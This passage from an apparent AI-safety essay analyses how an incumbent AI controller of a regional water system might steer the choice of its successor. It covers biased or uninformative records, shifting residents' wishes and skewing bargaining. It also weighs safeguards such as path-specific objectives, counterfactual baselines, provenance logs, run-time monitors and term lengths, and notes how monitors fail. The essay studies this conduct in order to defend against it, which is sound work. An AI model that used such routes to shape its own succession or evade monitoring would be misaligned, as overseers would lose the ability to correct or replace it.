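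These last two points matter for the water region. A controller that picks one of 100 pump settings each hour outputs about 6.6 bits an hour, or 1,100 a week, and residents notice the water itself more than any message hidden in the settings. An elicitor is the more obvious danger, but it could hardly ask a useful question if limited to a few bits.

### Removing the motive

Designers can leave an effect out of the policy's score instead of forbidding it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this for delicate state, their term for a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. They suggest a person's political beliefs as a possible example. A path-specific objective measures how much reward an action would bring if it affected everything except the delicate state.

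To calculate this, the designers simulate how the delicate state would develop under a baseline policy. They then score each action by its effects on the rest of the world, taking the delicate state from that simulation. In a toy environment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so it has no motive to push them and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

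Designers could treat the choice of successor as delicate, although Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss succession. One of their reasons for calling something delicate would apply here, namely that roles have been deliberately divided, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

In the earlier example, steering was worthwhile whenever later outcomes had a weight above 0.2. If the score is instead calculated with the successor that people would have derived after a baseline term, the incumbent loses 1 unit by steering and gains nothing, whatever the weight. The incumbent would still get credit for leaving water in the reservoirs, because that successor could use it. But if old logs are valuable only because they help people derive a better successor, losing them doesn't lower the score, so the designers still need a penalty or a clause to protect the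 logs.

The method depends heavily on simulation, because experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. The designers would have to model how stakeholders and reviewers would have behaved under the baseline. They could use a cruder substitute, such as holding people's wishes at their initial values, but this works only if those wishes would have changed little anyway.

The method also assumes that the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box, for example, opens if someone presses the right spots, but not if someone uses it as a mallet. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. Treating readers' interests as delicate slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the interests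 still drifted, as they did even when a recommender chose articles at random.

The water region is unstable in the same way. High pressure encourages people to buy power showers whether or not the incumbent gains from it. A path-specific objective would therefore remove a motive for influence but leave much of the influence in place. Confirming that some other system is stable would also be difficult, because nobody has a general way to prove stability, even though one example is enough to prove instability.

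### Comparing with a term that didn't happen

Designers can also use a baseline policy in the derivation itself, by deriving the successor from the specification people would have given if that policy had been in force. Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual goal like this on their grid with the two parents. Their baseline policy walked straight to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. In one test, all four pairs of answers were equally likely. An ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected to earn 5.2. By the mother's standard it averaged only 2.45, since her answer often differed from his. The counterfactual agent took the longer walk to the mother and averaged 5.0. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by construction, because the researchers judged both agents by its goal, but it does show that this agent no longer chose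 its source for convenience.

Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent can estimate a counterfactual goal only if it can learn the process that produces people's instructions, and if that process works the same way in the real and imagined histories. The calculation can require a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made under the baseline. For example, if the incumbent's deeper pumping reveals a pesticide in the groundwater and residents demand a filter, a specification based on a term with shallower pumping would not include that demand.

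One proposed remedy is to give the agent no motive to resist changes to the learning process itself, so that users can switch to their current instructions if the counterfactual ones cause trouble. Stakeholders in a succession could have a similar right to overrule the counterfactual specification. If they used it often, the incumbent's influence would return.

A water company could replace some of this guesswork with observation by keeping a few randomly chosen districts on the human operators' old schedule. Suppose that at the end of the term, 48% of residents in those districts want larger reserves, compared with 62% elsewhere. The incumbent has apparently raised support by about 14 percentage points, and the stakeholders can discuss why before deciding which figure should count. If the old schedule has a gain of 0.9 and the incumbent's is 0.7, modellers could also learn the strength of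 the pumps by comparing similar districts.

However, the districts share reservoirs and local news, so the incumbent would affect the comparison group too, and the 14 points might understate its influence. Residents of the comparison districts might also get worse service for the whole term, which would be hard to justify if the incumbent were clearly better.

### Deriving the successor twice

Reviewers can look for influence by asking for two derivations, one using all the data and one leaving out everything the incumbent could have affected. The modellers must then explain any important difference between the two successors.

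Successors derived with and without the incumbent's record can differ because that record supplies useful information, so a difference doesn't prove that the incumbent steered. Suppose human operators used a gain of 0.9 before the incumbent took over with 0.7. If *b* is known to lie between 0.2 and 1.2, the cautious method gives the successor a gain of 1.33 from the operators' record alone. Adding the incumbent's record settles the value of *b*, and the successor's gain becomes 1.2.

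Agreement between the two derivations doesn't rule out steering either. If the human operators had also used a gain of 0.7 and the sign of *b* was in doubt, both derivations would choose 0.7. The incumbent would then pass the test even if it had deliberately avoided any variation so that its successor would copy it. The incumbent may also have influenced both derivations through the stakeholders, who remember the last twenty years in either case.

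The reviewers could use a survey from before the incumbent's term, but old data become less accurate as the incumbent changes the region, and mixing them with newer data can be misleading. Suppose people with power showers start to react more strongly to a drop in pressure, so that *a*, the growth of a deviation without the pumps, rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The multiplier in the operators' old record was 0.3 at a gain of 0.9, and the new one is 0.7 at a gain of 0.7. Modellers who combine the two and assume that nothing has changed would calculate *b* = 2, twice the real value, and give the successor a gain of 1.05, when 1.4 would be best. The laboratory's random amounts avoid this error because they let the modellers estimate both *a* and *b* from the incumbent's term alone.

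A difference between the successors could therefore reflect new information, a real change in the region or a distorted record. To find out which, the modellers can restore the excluded sources separately and in combination. With three sources, such as sensor logs, inspection reports and a household survey, eight derivations cover every combination. A computer could repeat the policy search eight times, but people repeating a negotiation would remember the earlier rounds.

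### Keeping the incumbent out of the derivation

The incumbent should not choose the modellers' data, write reports for the reviewers or interview the stakeholders. Any AI services that do this work must also be independent of the incumbent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that when a model evaluates another system, the value of its evidence depends on how independent it is of that system and whether its simulations cover the relevant conditions. The survey also warns that shared representations and data can make components fail together. A modeller built from the same base network as the incumbent could have the same blind spots, even if it ran on a separate computer.

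People also need to keep control of the modelling. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automated world modelling because automation would expose people to an AI system's mistakes or scheming. It recommends narrow AI assistants that help human experts write models people can audit. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. Her programme has not yet achieved this, and if the tools fall short, the human check could become a formality.

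The main drawback of separation is that the modellers lose what the incumbent has learned. For example, it may have learned that a certain valve sticks in frost, which isn't in any log. The modellers could let the incumbent submit such claims and test them before using them. The claim about the valve is easy to test, but it is much harder to test a claim that experiments with the pump settings would be too dangerous. That claim would also help an incumbent that was trying to get its successor to copy it.

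### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each part of a model or specification came from and who changed it. Ammann plans tools that store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects with their full history, including abandoned versions. When two edits conflict, the tools would show which constraint the combination violates, as well as the textual difference. If the new specification had a weaker limit on nitrate, a reviewer could trace the change to a particular survey and the readings that respondents saw, then check whether the incumbent could have affected either. The modellers could use the same history to identify which data to leave out of the second derivation.

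Designers need to protect the record. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a log of business agents' actions that accepts only additions and makes tampering evident. A monitor checks each new event against safety rules. If it finds a violation, it can pause the agent, undo the agent's actions or alert someone. It also counts the cases where it can't determine whether a rule was broken.

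The append-only log in this design prevents anyone from quietly deleting a reading, but it can still contain false readings from physical sensors, and it has no record of leak inspections that nobody carried out. The paper therefore claims too much when it says the design gives the monitor a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's behaviour.

### Checking the model while the controller runs

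Ammann also plans run-time monitoring, which checks whether new observations fit the mathematical model and alerts people when they don't. Monitoring would have caught the false model of the pumps, but only after the succession, because the model fits everything recorded under the incumbent. Under the successor's gain of 3.2, the model predicts that a deviation of 10 units will shrink to within 1 unit of zero, but the pressure overshoots its target by 20 units. The monitor could detect this within the hour and hand control to a backup with a gain of 0.7, which would reduce the deviation to 10 units and then to 5.

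The laboratory's random amounts would allow an earlier warning. The false model puts *b* at 0.2, which is 0.8 below its real value. After 625 hours, or 26 days, the standard error is 0.4, half that gap, so the monitor could warn the modellers before they derive the successor.

The choice of backup also affects succession. Designers may well choose the incumbent's rule, since it may have the longest record of safe operation. The incumbent would then return whenever a successor failed. Human operators or a separately designed controller could serve as the backup instead, but the designers would have less evidence about how well either would perform.

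Monitors can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts among the causes. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off by chance for about 0.27% of normal readings. A sensor read hourly would produce about 24 false alarms a year. With 1,000 such sensors, staff would get about 65 a day and might soon ignore them. A wider threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss a meter's gradual wear.

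The paper recommends watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as more frequent interventions, and deciding in advance who must respond to each alert and by when. In a succession, the person or system that responds should be independent of the incumbent policy, which might otherwise dismiss evidence against its own model.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to anyone who promises certainty. The essay's defence is that a guarantee applies only to a model of the world, and monitoring is there in case the model is wrong. The commenter also doubts that anyone can build useful models that reliably cover what the real world might do. If that is right, safety would depend mostly on monitoring.

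### Shorter guarantees

A proof about the next few hours is easier to produce than one about the next twenty years. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They also mention hardware that works only for a limited time, which could help enforce an end date. However, the next proof must be ready sooner if the period is shorter.

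*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that requires predicting only about two steps ahead. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a more cautious one could still bring it back to safety. Suppose the cautious controller can recover from any deviation of up to 30 units. If *b* might be as high as 1.2, a gain of 3.2 could turn a deviation of 10 units into 25 after one step and 62 after two. A check that allowed for this possibility would switch to the cautious controller before the pressure went out of range.

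A controller with a short guarantee could still stay in place for decades if it passed a new check every two hours. None of those checks would reveal a slowly falling aquifer or an uninformative record. People reconsider the world model and the specification only when they carry out a new derivation.

A safe mode could still help with the bargaining. If a backup controller takes over whenever talks fail, what each side gets without a deal no longer depends on how the incumbent shares out the water. Suppose the backup would give farmers and townspeople 4 units each. The standard bargaining solution then gives each group 5 of the 10 available units, even if the incumbent had been favouring the farmers. But the incumbent could shift the outcome by changing the ponds and wells that the backup inherits.

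### How long should a term be?

Frequent succession gives each incumbent less time to influence the next one, but it creates more occasions for influence. Suppose every incumbent shifts its successor by *s* units in the same direction, and each derivation passes on a fraction *m* of the shift that had already built up. The total shift approaches

s/(1 − m)

In an invented example, a twenty-year incumbent causes a shift of 10 units each term, and a thorough derivation passes on half of any earlier shift. Over many terms, the total shift approaches 20 units. A one-week incumbent might cause a shift of only 0.02 units, but if a hurried derivation passes on 99.9% of any earlier shift, the total also approaches 20. The weekly incumbent's influence is 500 times weaker, but people correct almost nothing between terms. Shorter terms therefore help only if the derivations remain thorough enough.

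More reviews also mean more chances for a mistake. If each review has a 5% chance of missing a distorted record, and the mistakes are independent, then over twenty successions with distorted records, the chance of missing at least one is 64%.

Several of the safeguards work badly with one-week terms. In 168 hours, the laboratory's random amounts give a standard error of 0.77 for *b*, too large to show whether *b* is positive or negative. To reduce the standard error to 0.1 within the week, the laboratory would need amounts nearly eight times as large, which would increase the variance of the pressure by about 60%. It could instead combine data from sixty terms, but only if the region stayed much the same. Deriving the successor twice, with and without the week's data, would also reveal little, because a series of similar incumbents produced the rest of the data, and the reviewers would have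 to exclude the whole series.

Twenty-year terms leave plenty of time for experiments and consultation, but the older data become stale, a mistake can last for decades, and people may forget what life was like under any other controller. In the water region, a term of about two years seems easier to defend than either extreme. It is long enough for 10,000 hours of random variation and a proper consultation, but ends before most new orchards mature. The designers could still require fresh safety proofs every few hours during the term.

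The table shows how the safeguards affect four routes of influence. A dash means little or no effect.

| Safeguard | False or biased records | Uninformative records | Changed wishes | Shifted bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement and random variation | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Clauses in the specification | Limits | Limits, if they require experiments | Limits, mainly for large groups | Limits |
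| Path-specific objective | Removes the motive | Removes the motive | Removes the motive | Removes the motive |
| Districts under a baseline policy | – | Limits | Detects | – |
| Second derivation without the incumbent's data | Detects some | Detects some | – | – |
| Separation from modelling and review | Limits | – | Limits, during consultation | – |
| Provenance records | Detects later changes | – | Helps to trace | – |
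| Run-time checks | Detects some | Detects model errors, often after succession | – | – |
| Short guarantees with an independent backup | – | Limits the harm | – | Limits |
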